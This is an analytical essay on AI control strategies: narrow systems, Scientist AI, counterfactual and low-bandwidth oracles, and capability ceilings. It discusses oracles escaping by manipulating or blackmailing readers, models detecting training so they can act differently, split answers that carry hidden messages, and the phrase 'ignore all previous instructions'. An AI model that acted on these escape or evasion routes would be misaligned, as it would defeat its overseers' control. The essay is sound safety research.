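Microsoft AI has made single-field ability a stated aim. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* a team to build systems that address particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have real limits on their autonomy. He expects a medical superintelligence with expert performance across all of diagnosis within a few years. He also expects AI to help make clean energy cheap and abundant before 2040 through better batteries, materials and power grids, and perhaps fusion. He thinks this approach can deliver almost all the benefits of AI without its worst dangers.

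Suleyman says that a series of domain-specific superintelligences "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" than an unlimited one. He gives little argument for this, but his account of an unlimited superintelligence suggests one. Such a system would know every aspect of science and society and continually improve itself, so people would have to keep containing it forever. A system that knew only radiology would have fewer ways to do harm or get around its restrictions, and testers could cover much more of what it might do.

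That reasoning depends on the system lacking knowledge outside its field. It is much weaker if developers take a general-purpose model and tell it to stick to radiology. Suleyman's own examples also stretch the idea of a domain. Clean energy involves chemistry, manufacturing and supply chain management, and his remaining example, a companion that helps everyone learn, work and feel supported, hardly belongs to a domain.

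### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best evidence for single-field systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids fixes the shape, but how it does so had eluded scientists for half a century, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). One approach was to simulate the physical forces on the chain, but this took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, and models of the forces were not accurate enough, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold's second version.

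AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and compares it with related sequences, mostly from other species. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins as templates. *Starting at Go*, an article on how machine learning came to dominate protein structure prediction, explains why related sequences help. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart on the chain. If one becomes bulkier, for example, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. Enough of these paired changes reveal which parts of the chain lie next to each other. AlphaFold learned to turn such clues into a structure by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that experimenters have built up over decades. It outputs a position for each atom and a confidence estimate for each part of the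 structure.

The main test of AlphaFold's accuracy was CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. In 2020, AlphaFold's average score on 96 targets was 0.88 out of 1, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. The score is the average of the shares of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. Shares of 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%, for example, would give a score of 0.85. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, found many of its predictions essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

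Experiments are slow because a laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and any of these steps can fail. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35% of human proteins had any entry in the archive, often for just a fragment, even though scientists had deposited more than 50,000 human structures. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses about the rest. Someone studying an unfamiliar protein can use the predicted shape to guess where a drug might attach or which mutation would break the protein, and test that guess first.

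AlphaFold therefore passed the limit on human prediction. People could already find a protein's structure by experiment, but they could not reliably work it out from the sequence. AlphaFold can, and it covers proteins far faster than experimenters do. It did not surpass experiments in accuracy, since assessors score its predictions against experimental results. Its predictions are also within human comprehension, because a biologist can read a predicted structure as easily as a measured one. However, a predicted structure does not explain how the chain physically folds.

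Its success also depended on unusually good conditions. People had chosen the problem, agreed on how to score solutions, and spent decades building an archive of correct answers in a standard format, which few other fields have.

The later systems do more of what drug designers need. Fortune (2025) reports that AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, was far more useful for drug discovery than its predecessors. Also in 2024, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, signed research deals with the drug makers Novartis and Eli Lilly. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) presented its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a protein and a small molecule fit together for pairs very different from the training examples. It can also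 find unknown docking sites in seconds from a protein's sequence alone, and it predicts how strongly a molecule will bind. Scientists usually calculate binding strength with slow physics simulations, as Briefly's *An AlphaFold 4* notes, though Boltz-2, an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could already predict it in 2025. Isomorphic has published little about how IsoDDE works, so outsiders can't build on it as they did on AlphaFold. In May, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $2.1 billion in new funding, largely to apply the engine to its own drug candidates.

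These systems have taken on more tasks as the problem required, from predicting the shape of a single protein to choosing a molecule that might treat a disease, though all of these tasks are within molecular biology. But the systems help mainly with the early steps of making a medicine, and people still do the laboratory work and run the trials.

### MAI-DxO

Suleyman's own showcase is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, which diagnoses difficult medical cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks its cases for difficulty and teaching value. The diagnostician, either a doctor or an AI, gets two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the diagnostician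 asks for. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, the model invents a plausible result, so that a missing one doesn't hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model marks the final diagnosis against the published one. The study also adds up what the tests and visits would have cost.

For comparison, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain worked on the 56 most recent cases. They had a median of 12 years' experience and all were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. The researchers told them not to use search engines, AI or other online sources, because the doctors could have found the published cases that way. They took about 12 minutes per case.

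| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (average) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases and the doctors' figures only 56, but the systems did slightly better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. The doctors averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%, which is still below GPT-4o's score. Suleyman is therefore wrong to write that human doctors "max out at about 20%".

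MAI-DxO has one general-purpose language model, not a medical one, play five doctors who debate what to do next. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another chooses tests that would tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks for mistakes. In the results above, the language model is OpenAI's o3. The researchers also tried models from several other companies, and the arrangement improved accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

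In one case, a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

With o3, MAI-DxO mostly saved money. A single run with no spending limit cost 40% less than o3 alone and was 3.3 points more accurate, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Combining several runs gave a significant gain of 6.9 points. On its own, o3 was almost 59 points ahead of the doctors, so about nine-tenths of MAI-DxO's lead over them came from the general-purpose model, and the rest from giving that model a narrow job and a good procedure for doing it.

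Nori and colleagues attribute the lead to breadth. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors choose between range and depth, while the models have both. They ask whether it would be fairer to compare the system with a whole hospital. Each case also had a published diagnosis to mark against, so doctors had already solved it. MAI-DxO therefore outperformed what one generalist can work out alone, in a short time, without looking anything up. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

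The result supports part of the single-field position, since restricting the system to questions, tests and a diagnosis didn't reduce its accuracy. It doesn't show that a system that knew only medicine could do as well, because the researchers didn't test one. It also gives little support to Suleyman's claim about containment. AlphaFold can only output the positions of atoms, whatever the request. The model inside MAI-DxO, like the clinic's appointment sorter, keeps all its other knowledge, and new instructions can make it use that knowledge. Only the restrictions around the model contain MAI-DxO, and a company could put the same restrictions around a model of any breadth.

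### Problems that cross several fields

Suppose children in one town develop a rare illness because a factory upstream has been releasing a solvent, which turns poisonous in the river mud and seeps into the wells. A medical system could recognise the symptoms, a chemistry system could predict how the solvent breaks down, and a third system could trace the groundwater, if someone asked each the right question. But none of them would have grounds to link the illness to the factory. If the hardest problems are like this one, narrow systems could handle every part very well and still miss the answer.

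Drexler replies that coordination is a task like any other. Human organisations regularly do things that none of their members could do alone. A firm that builds a chemical plant needs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, who learn their trades separately. The manager who coordinates them needs only a little of what each one knows. Drexler notes that a similar division of labour can arise inside a single AI system. One translation system from 2017 had thousands of small networks and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the small networks specialised in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them any.

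He also describes how a new task could be matched with the right service. We can picture all possible tasks laid out on a floor, with similar tasks close together and each service covering some of the floor like a tile. Computers can do something like this by representing each task and service as a long list of numbers and looking for the closest match. The online retailer Alibaba already matches customers with products this way among billions of items. If no tile covered a task, the task would go to a slower service that builds a new one to fill the gap.

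Sending each task to a specialized system works well when the task's description resembles the service it needs. But "Explain why these children are ill" sounds like a medical question, even when the answer lies in the chemistry of river mud. Before anyone can send the right question to the chemistry system, some person or system has to know enough about both subjects to suspect a connection.

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) gives that role to a general model. He admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models might become, and now writes that generality is itself "a specialty". A large model would interpret the request, keep track of the context and delegate tasks to smaller ones. He cites Biomni, a system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

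Drexler thinks the economics favour this division. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, needs about ten times as much training data, so it costs about 100 times as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, giving ten times as many parameters in total. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum essay by a self-described outsider, similarly bets that 1,000 narrow networks would beat one general system with the same data and computing power. But Drexler's calculation covers only computation. He acknowledges that the costs of finding experts, preparing their data and coordinating the models have so far made one big general model the easier choice, though he expects AI to lower them.

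The same forum essay says that narrow systems also carry immense risks, from misuse and poor alignment, but argues that they could not take over. Its reason is that developers freeze a network once they release it, and a frozen network can't remember which steps of a plan it has finished. This no longer offers much protection, because agents built on frozen models now carry out long plans by keeping notes on what they have done.

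A general coordinator brings back some of the danger that narrow systems were supposed to avoid. Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, expects any attempt to split AI into services to fail, either because the pieces leave out what makes intelligence powerful or because one of them contains enough general intelligence to be as hard to align as a single general agent. Drexler never assumed that the pieces would be limited in intelligence. He relies on keeping them separate and having some criticise the plans of others, which he thinks would make it hard for them to conspire against people. He also suggests restricting what the coordinator knows and which services it may use, but warns that a coordinator with little ability of its own could still direct enormous resources.

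People could instead keep every AI narrow and do the coordinating themselves. In the town with the sick children, an epidemiologist might think of the factory, ask the chemistry system about the solvent and pass its answer to the system that traces groundwater. The investigation would move at the epidemiologist's pace and would succeed only if the epidemiologist thought of the factory.

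## The case for systems that know a great deal but do not act

A system that knew medicine, chemistry and hydrology might have connected the sick children to the factory without an epidemiologist having to think of it first. Making that connection would not have required permission to do anything about the factory. Advocates of tool AI and oracles want systems like this. They hold that understanding the world and trying to change it are separate abilities, so a system could know everything relevant to a problem without pursuing any goal.

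Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of MIRI (then the Singularity Institute). His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study of oracles. It warned that an oracle with its own goals could pursue them through its answers, for example by bribing or blackmailing its readers.

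Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build safer AI, and he hopes to do this by training a system that has no goals. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) instead assume that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, has dangerous goals. They design its rewards or outputs so that it can't escape by manipulating people.

### A system with no stake in the answer

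In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ways a system can affect the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves that lead to a win, whereas a program that learns to sort pictures by matching past examples need not pursue any outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters caused by loss of control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have very few affordances and no goals, but no limit on its intelligence.

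Aguirre's scheme also has three properties, but one of them is breadth, which Bengio's group would leave unrestricted. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from preferences about what happens. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio offers as a model the laws of physics, which describe how the world works without favouring any outcome. A very good simulator of those laws would give trustworthy answers.

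The analogy shows that knowledge can exist without preferences. But training a huge neural network may not produce such knowledge, because nobody writes the network's contents line by line as a programmer writes a simulator.

### How a Scientist AI would answer questions

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The weight of each theory depends on how well it fits the data and how briefly someone could state it:

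$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times 2^{-\text{length in bits}}$$

Suppose some patients on a new drug develop a rash. One theory is that the drug caused it, and another is that a contaminated batch did. If the drug theory is three bits shorter, it starts with $2^3 = 8$ times the weight. If the observed rashes are four times as likely under the batch theory, the odds become 8 to 4 in favor of the drug theory, so its probability is two-thirds. A doctor asks how likely a patient is to get a rash from a clean batch. The chance is 30% under the drug theory and 3% under the batch theory, so the answer is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 30\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3\% = 21\%$.

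Ordinary training might produce a system that settles on one theory and answers either 30% or 3%. Bengio and colleagues think averaging the theories' predictions is safer, because a system that ignores a plausible theory can be confidently wrong about a danger.

Keeping the world model separate from the inference machine may also make the system more capable. AlphaGo could generate its own practice games from the rules of Go, and Bengio's group hopes to do something similar in science. The world model would generate invented cases from its theories, and the inference machine would train on them, including situations nobody has recorded. More computing power would then bring its answers closer to the probabilities the theories and data imply, even without new data.

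The world model might still miss the best theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The searcher can guess where mountains are likely to be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. To reduce this risk, they would include all existing scientific theories among the candidates. On problems that people have failed to solve, success would depend on how well the system invents new theories, and nobody has tested that at scale.

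### How training is meant to avoid goals

Today's language models first learn to predict human text, which contains plenty of lies, schemes and self-protection. Developers then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio's group would replace both stages because it suspects they can produce goals that nobody intended.

Scientist AI would learn from "contextualized" data instead of ordinary text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording measurements and proved theorems as facts, and most other text only as something that a particular source wrote. If a thousand websites claimed that a herb cures flu, the data would record that each site made the claim and leave open whether the herb works. The system would have to consider different explanations for the claims, including that the herb works and that the sites copied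 one another. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same idea to attacks on chatbots. The system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a fact about what someone wrote, and would have no training that inclined it to obey.

Scientist AI would have a rule called consequence-invariance instead of rewards for pleasing people. Under this rule, nothing that happens as a result of its answers may affect its training. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes the prediction come true by throwing the game. Scientist AI would train on a fixed collection of records, so influencing events could not improve its score. Developers could not choose between two versions by checking which made better predictions after release, though they could add later observations to the records for a new round of training.

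The rule against rewarding a Scientist AI for the effects of its outputs could limit some of its abilities, because Silver and Sutton expect agents to become superhuman through such rewards. A Scientist AI could learn from records of robot experiments which grips tend to hold, but developers could not reward it for gripping something well.

Bengio's group adds several precautions. The system would keep no memory between questions, and people could ask it about an imaginary world in which its answer has no effect. A theory with a hidden agenda would also be longer and so get less weight. Ten extra bits would divide its weight by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

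Training might still produce a dangerous system by accident. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this risk, under stated assumptions:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If all possible untrained systems are sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group. $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. They argue that $R$ is tiny because a catastrophe would require many false reassurances that are consistent with each other. Suppose 40 separate estimates of harm would all have to be too low, and each is too low by chance half the time. Only about one system in a trillion would make all 40 errors. Even if training multiplied this share by a billion, the risk would be about 0.1%.

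The errors in this example are independent, but a single false belief, such as that a certain virus can't spread through the air, could lower all 40 estimates at once. The theorem doesn't give values of $C$ and $R$ for a real network, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data.

LawZero concluded from the result that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of training, but there is a trade-off when people use the system, because a safeguard would withhold some accurate answers. Before answering, the system would estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of harms its designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance at 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so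 it gives no prediction.

Someone working on an antidote might need an answer that the system withholds. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true for a doctor in an emergency.

### How it would help research

Bengio's group thinks scientists could use such a system at every stage of research without letting it act. After learning from the existing data, the system would look for the experiment with the largest expected information gain, meaning the one likely to do most to show which theory is right. In the rash example, doctors would learn little from testing more of the suspect batch, because both theories predict rashes. Testing a clean batch would let them tell the theories apart, since one predicts rashes in 30% of patients and the other in 3%.

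Nobody could list every possible experiment, so another network would learn to propose good ones by practising on simulated results. In each round, it would propose an experiment, the world model would supply a theory, and the inference machine would supply a result that might occur if the theory were true. Scientists would use a second Scientist AI to screen the proposals for danger, then run the chosen experiment and add the results to the data.

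This would give the system much of the advantage that Branwen attributes to agents, the ability to choose what to learn from. Scientists would do the physical work that robots do in a self-driving lab, though somewhat more slowly.

For work within one field, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a broad Scientist AI to train a narrow one. The narrow system might inherit some of the broad system's ability to generalise while learning only the relevant science.

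### What exists in late 2026

Most of this is still a plan. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The following January, he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" people can build AI without hidden goals. His group's 2025 paper acknowledged that researchers had tested its proposed methods for finding theories only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims but does not give a finished procedure.

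In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. As of November, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI's first task will be to check the actions of other AI systems and block those that seem too risky. No one can yet compare its scientific ability with an agent's.

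In one of the experiments that LawZero has published, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal signals while it processed one sentence in a passage, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish dropout, a disturbance that developers have used in training, from random noise, which developers sometimes add when a model is in use. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently afterwards. That matters for training a safe system, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI design.

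### An oracle scored on answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke make much more pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and chooses whichever answer brings it the most reward. Escaping would bring it the highest reward, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer.

The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

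1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. Call its value $F$.
2. The oracle gives an answer, $o$.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, with a small probability such as 1%.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the real value of $F$ and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
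5. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

In symbols, the reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The score $S$ has to be one that rewards honest estimates, such as $-(F-o)^2$. Suppose the share price is equally likely to end up at 10 or 20. An answer of 15 always loses 25 points, while an answer of 10 loses either nothing or 100 points, which averages 50. The oracle does best by giving its true average.

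The oracle is rewarded only in the 1% of cases when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from a manipulative answer. Rewarding it so rarely makes its average reward a hundred times smaller but doesn't change which answer is best. When people do read the answer, they therefore get the oracle's honest estimate of what would happen if nobody read it.

This design allows answers of any length and many questions at once, but it limits people to questions whose answers an automatic system can score. Such a system could not score a theory of what bats experience, though a proof checker could easily score a mathematical proof. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment whenever the random draw hides the answer. A hospital that asked separately about 300 treatments, with a 1% chance of hiding each answer, should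 expect to run about three trials to score answers that nobody reads, and it would have to be willing to run any of the 300.

People also lose the answers that the draw hides. They can't ask another oracle the same question, because the first one might account for this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. An oracle that learns from experience learns only from hidden answers, so developers may have to hide far more than 1% of them at first. A very capable oracle might look for an answer that tricks the automatic scorer, so the scorer has to withstand manipulation.

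A prediction can be wrong if publishing it changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$ after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

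An oracle rewarded for its published predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, because $4.2 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. The prediction would have been perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it raised the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy, which is often a small loss. For example, a town deciding whether to build a flood barrier mainly needs to know how bad the flood will be if nobody acts on the forecast.

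### An oracle that picks from a list

People always read the answers of a low-bandwidth oracle, but it can only choose from a list that they have judged safe. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has $n$ companies and the chosen one finishes in place $r$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{n - r}{n - 1}$$

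If the oracle chooses among five companies, it earns a reward of 1 for picking the best, a half for the middle one and nothing for the worst. Each question is rewarded separately, so the oracle gains nothing by using one answer to set up later ones. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led to its release.

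An answer chosen from a list of $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among 1,024 options carries at most ten, enough to encode any two letters of the alphabet but not any three. Ten bits can still be very useful. If exactly one of 1,024 candidate drugs works, chemists who test them in random order will need about 500 tests on average to find it. With an oracle that always picks correctly, they will need only one.

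But someone has to put the right drug on the list. The oracle would need about 1,300 bits, or 130 ten-bit answers, to specify a new protein of 300 amino acids with 20 possibilities at each position. It couldn't deliver the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any reasonable number of answers. So a low-bandwidth oracle is good at choosing between ideas people already have, but it can rarely give them a new one.

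Splitting up a long answer doesn't easily get around this. Suppose people think five bits is the most they can safely read, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles could each give half of a dangerous message. But people often can't check half an answer. For example, nobody could judge a protein by its first two amino acids.

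The list allows questions that an automatic system could not score. People could ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund both the oracle's choice and another chosen at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better the judges thought its choice turned out. This method requires paying for an extra project each time, and the judges must be able to recognise good research.

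A low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own predictions come true, because people read its answers. Investors might buy a company's shares just because the oracle picked it. The design therefore suits questions whose best answer doesn't change when people read it.

Both designs assume that the oracle seeks exactly the reward its designers chose. Bengio's group warns that AI systems can learn goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge later. An oracle with such a goal might manipulate its readers even when it earned no reward for this, which would defeat the counterfactual design. A short list of allowed answers would still restrain it, at least for a single answer, because the dangerous message isn't on the list.

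### Gaining accuracy by changing the world

Genewein and colleagues object that a question-answering system in a world that persists between questions is already an agent, whose actions are the text it outputs. If it aims to make fewer errors in future, it has an incentive to make events more predictable or to get its users to ask easier questions. A traffic forecasting system, for instance, could become more accurate by sending everyone along the same few roads.

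This is a strong objection to training any system for accuracy over its whole working life. It is weaker against the designs above, because Scientist AI would train only on fixed records, the counterfactual oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, and the low-bandwidth oracle gets a separate reward for each question. But developers often improve their products by observing how users respond, as Google does with its maps. They would have to give this up to get the protection Scientist AI is meant to provide.

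Even a system without goals affects the world when people believe it. Suppose a bank will probably survive if an oracle calls it safe, but its customers will rush to withdraw their money if the oracle predicts that it will fail. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to explicit rules that people could inspect, written into the software around the oracle. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes the rules should favour, and that decision might affect the bank more than the oracle's knowledge does.

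### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good enough predictor can build an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have other software take those actions, and include the results in the next question. The user might even do this without meaning to create an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but someone with full control of the system could remove that safeguard. They accept that technical measures are not enough and call for laws and international treaties.

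Like Soares's point about consulting an oracle step by step, this objection is about safety, not usefulness. People who use the system only as a predictor give up speed and tireless execution, and perhaps some skills that come only with practice, but they can still ask it what to do.

Genewein and colleagues accept that AI may not strictly need agency to achieve superhuman performance, but they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents, largely because human oversight is slow and expensive. This is a prediction about what people will build and use, so it could be right even if agents are no better at finding answers. If two systems designed the same vaccine, the one that also ran the factories and arranged deliveries could get it to far more people in the first year.

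## The case for accepting less capable systems

Advocates of narrow systems and oracles hope to keep nearly all the ability that matters while giving up breadth or action. Others expect to lose some of that ability by keeping AI under control, and they accept the loss. Mustafa Suleyman told the news site Semafor in November 2025 that he wants to go as fast as possible but thinks people will have to give up some capability to stay in control (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). He called this "a very tough tradeoff" because humanity has never had to make it before. The claim that this is new is a little too strong, since governments have restricted nuclear technology for decades. Suleyman also expects Microsoft AI's plan for domain-specific systems to deliver almost all of AI's benefits.

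Suleyman gives language as an example. A model turns words and images into long lists of numbers that people can't read, and he wants people to control models in language they understand. This could make a model less capable. If it has to put each step of its reasoning into words, it picks each word or fragment from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000, so each choice conveys at most about 18 bits. The list of numbers behind that choice has thousands of entries and can hold far more information. A model that passed these lists from one step to the next might reason better than one that had to use words.

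In return, people can read the reasoning and may notice a bad plan before the system carries it out. But the text might leave out the system's real reasons, and people can read every line of a proof without understanding why it works.

Albergotti suspects that many businesses, including Microsoft's customers, would be content with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability. That may be true of a company automating its invoices, but a scientist with an unsolved problem needs more than average intelligence, however reliable it is.

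### OpenAI's proposal

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. OpenAI asks every leading developer to make the same commitment. Altman and Brockman still think that building smarter AI is imperative. They write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries increasingly need the most capable systems.

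One proposal has two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen the limits as people become more capable and as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what models do.

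This test resembles Suleyman's demand for readable language, and developers may already be struggling to meet it. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's Astra model alarming. He also thought news of changes to the model's design might start a race to the bottom, in which companies build systems ever harder to monitor.

The essay's most unusual claim is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. A perfectly aligned AI does what people intend, but people can only have intentions about choices they understand. Suppose a loyal AI offers a government two plans for the economy, and nobody can follow how they differ or what either would lead to in 30 years. The ministers would hardly be deciding anything by picking one, even though the AI would carry out their choice.

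People can sometimes control a system without understanding it. Airline passengers choose where to go without knowing how the plane works, and they can tell whether they have arrived. Someone who asks an AI for a proof is in a similar position if a proof checker can confirm the result. So the claim is more convincing for broad decisions whose results people can't easily judge than for questions with answers they can check.

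If perfect alignment isn't enough for control, then better alignment techniques can't by themselves justify a much smarter system, even though they are one of the conditions for loosening the limits. Better monitoring might justify one, and so might people becoming able to understand more.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if a company didn't. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Faisal adds that it has no timetable and no role for governments. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023, when it proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict the use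 of AI above a certain capability.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's two principles a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His criticism would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards and raised its own limit whenever it felt confident, but the second principle would be a real constraint if someone outside the company judged the evidence.

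### What a ceiling rules out

Suppose we could rate every problem by the ability needed to solve it. The best people can solve problems rated up to 100, and an unlimited AI could solve problems rated up to 200. An AI confined to proteins could still solve a protein problem rated 200. An oracle might solve a problem rated 200 in any field, as long as finding the answer didn't require it to act. An AI whose ability was capped at 120 could still solve problems rated up to 120 in every field, but none rated higher.

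A ceiling on ability is therefore the only one of these limits that rules out problems beyond human reach because they are too hard. The other limits rule out such a problem only if solving it requires something they forbid.

How much we lose depends on how high the ceiling is and how long it stays there. In the example, the AI can still solve problems rated between 100 and 120, which nobody has solved before. People may also learn from its solutions, as grandmasters did from AlphaZero. Suppose the ceiling is always 20% above the best people, and each round of AI discoveries makes people 10% more capable. The ceiling then rises from 120 to 132 after one round and passes 200 after six. If each round takes five years, people get solutions to the hardest problems after 30 years. If people don't improve, the ceiling stays at 120 and they never get those solutions.

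Ability doesn't lie on a single scale. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, makes this point with animals. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, each suited to the animal's life, so it makes little sense to rank them by overall intelligence. Anyone who wants to cap an AI system's ability relative to people's therefore has to decide whether a single-task system like AlphaFold is over the limit.

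### Perplexity as a measure of ability

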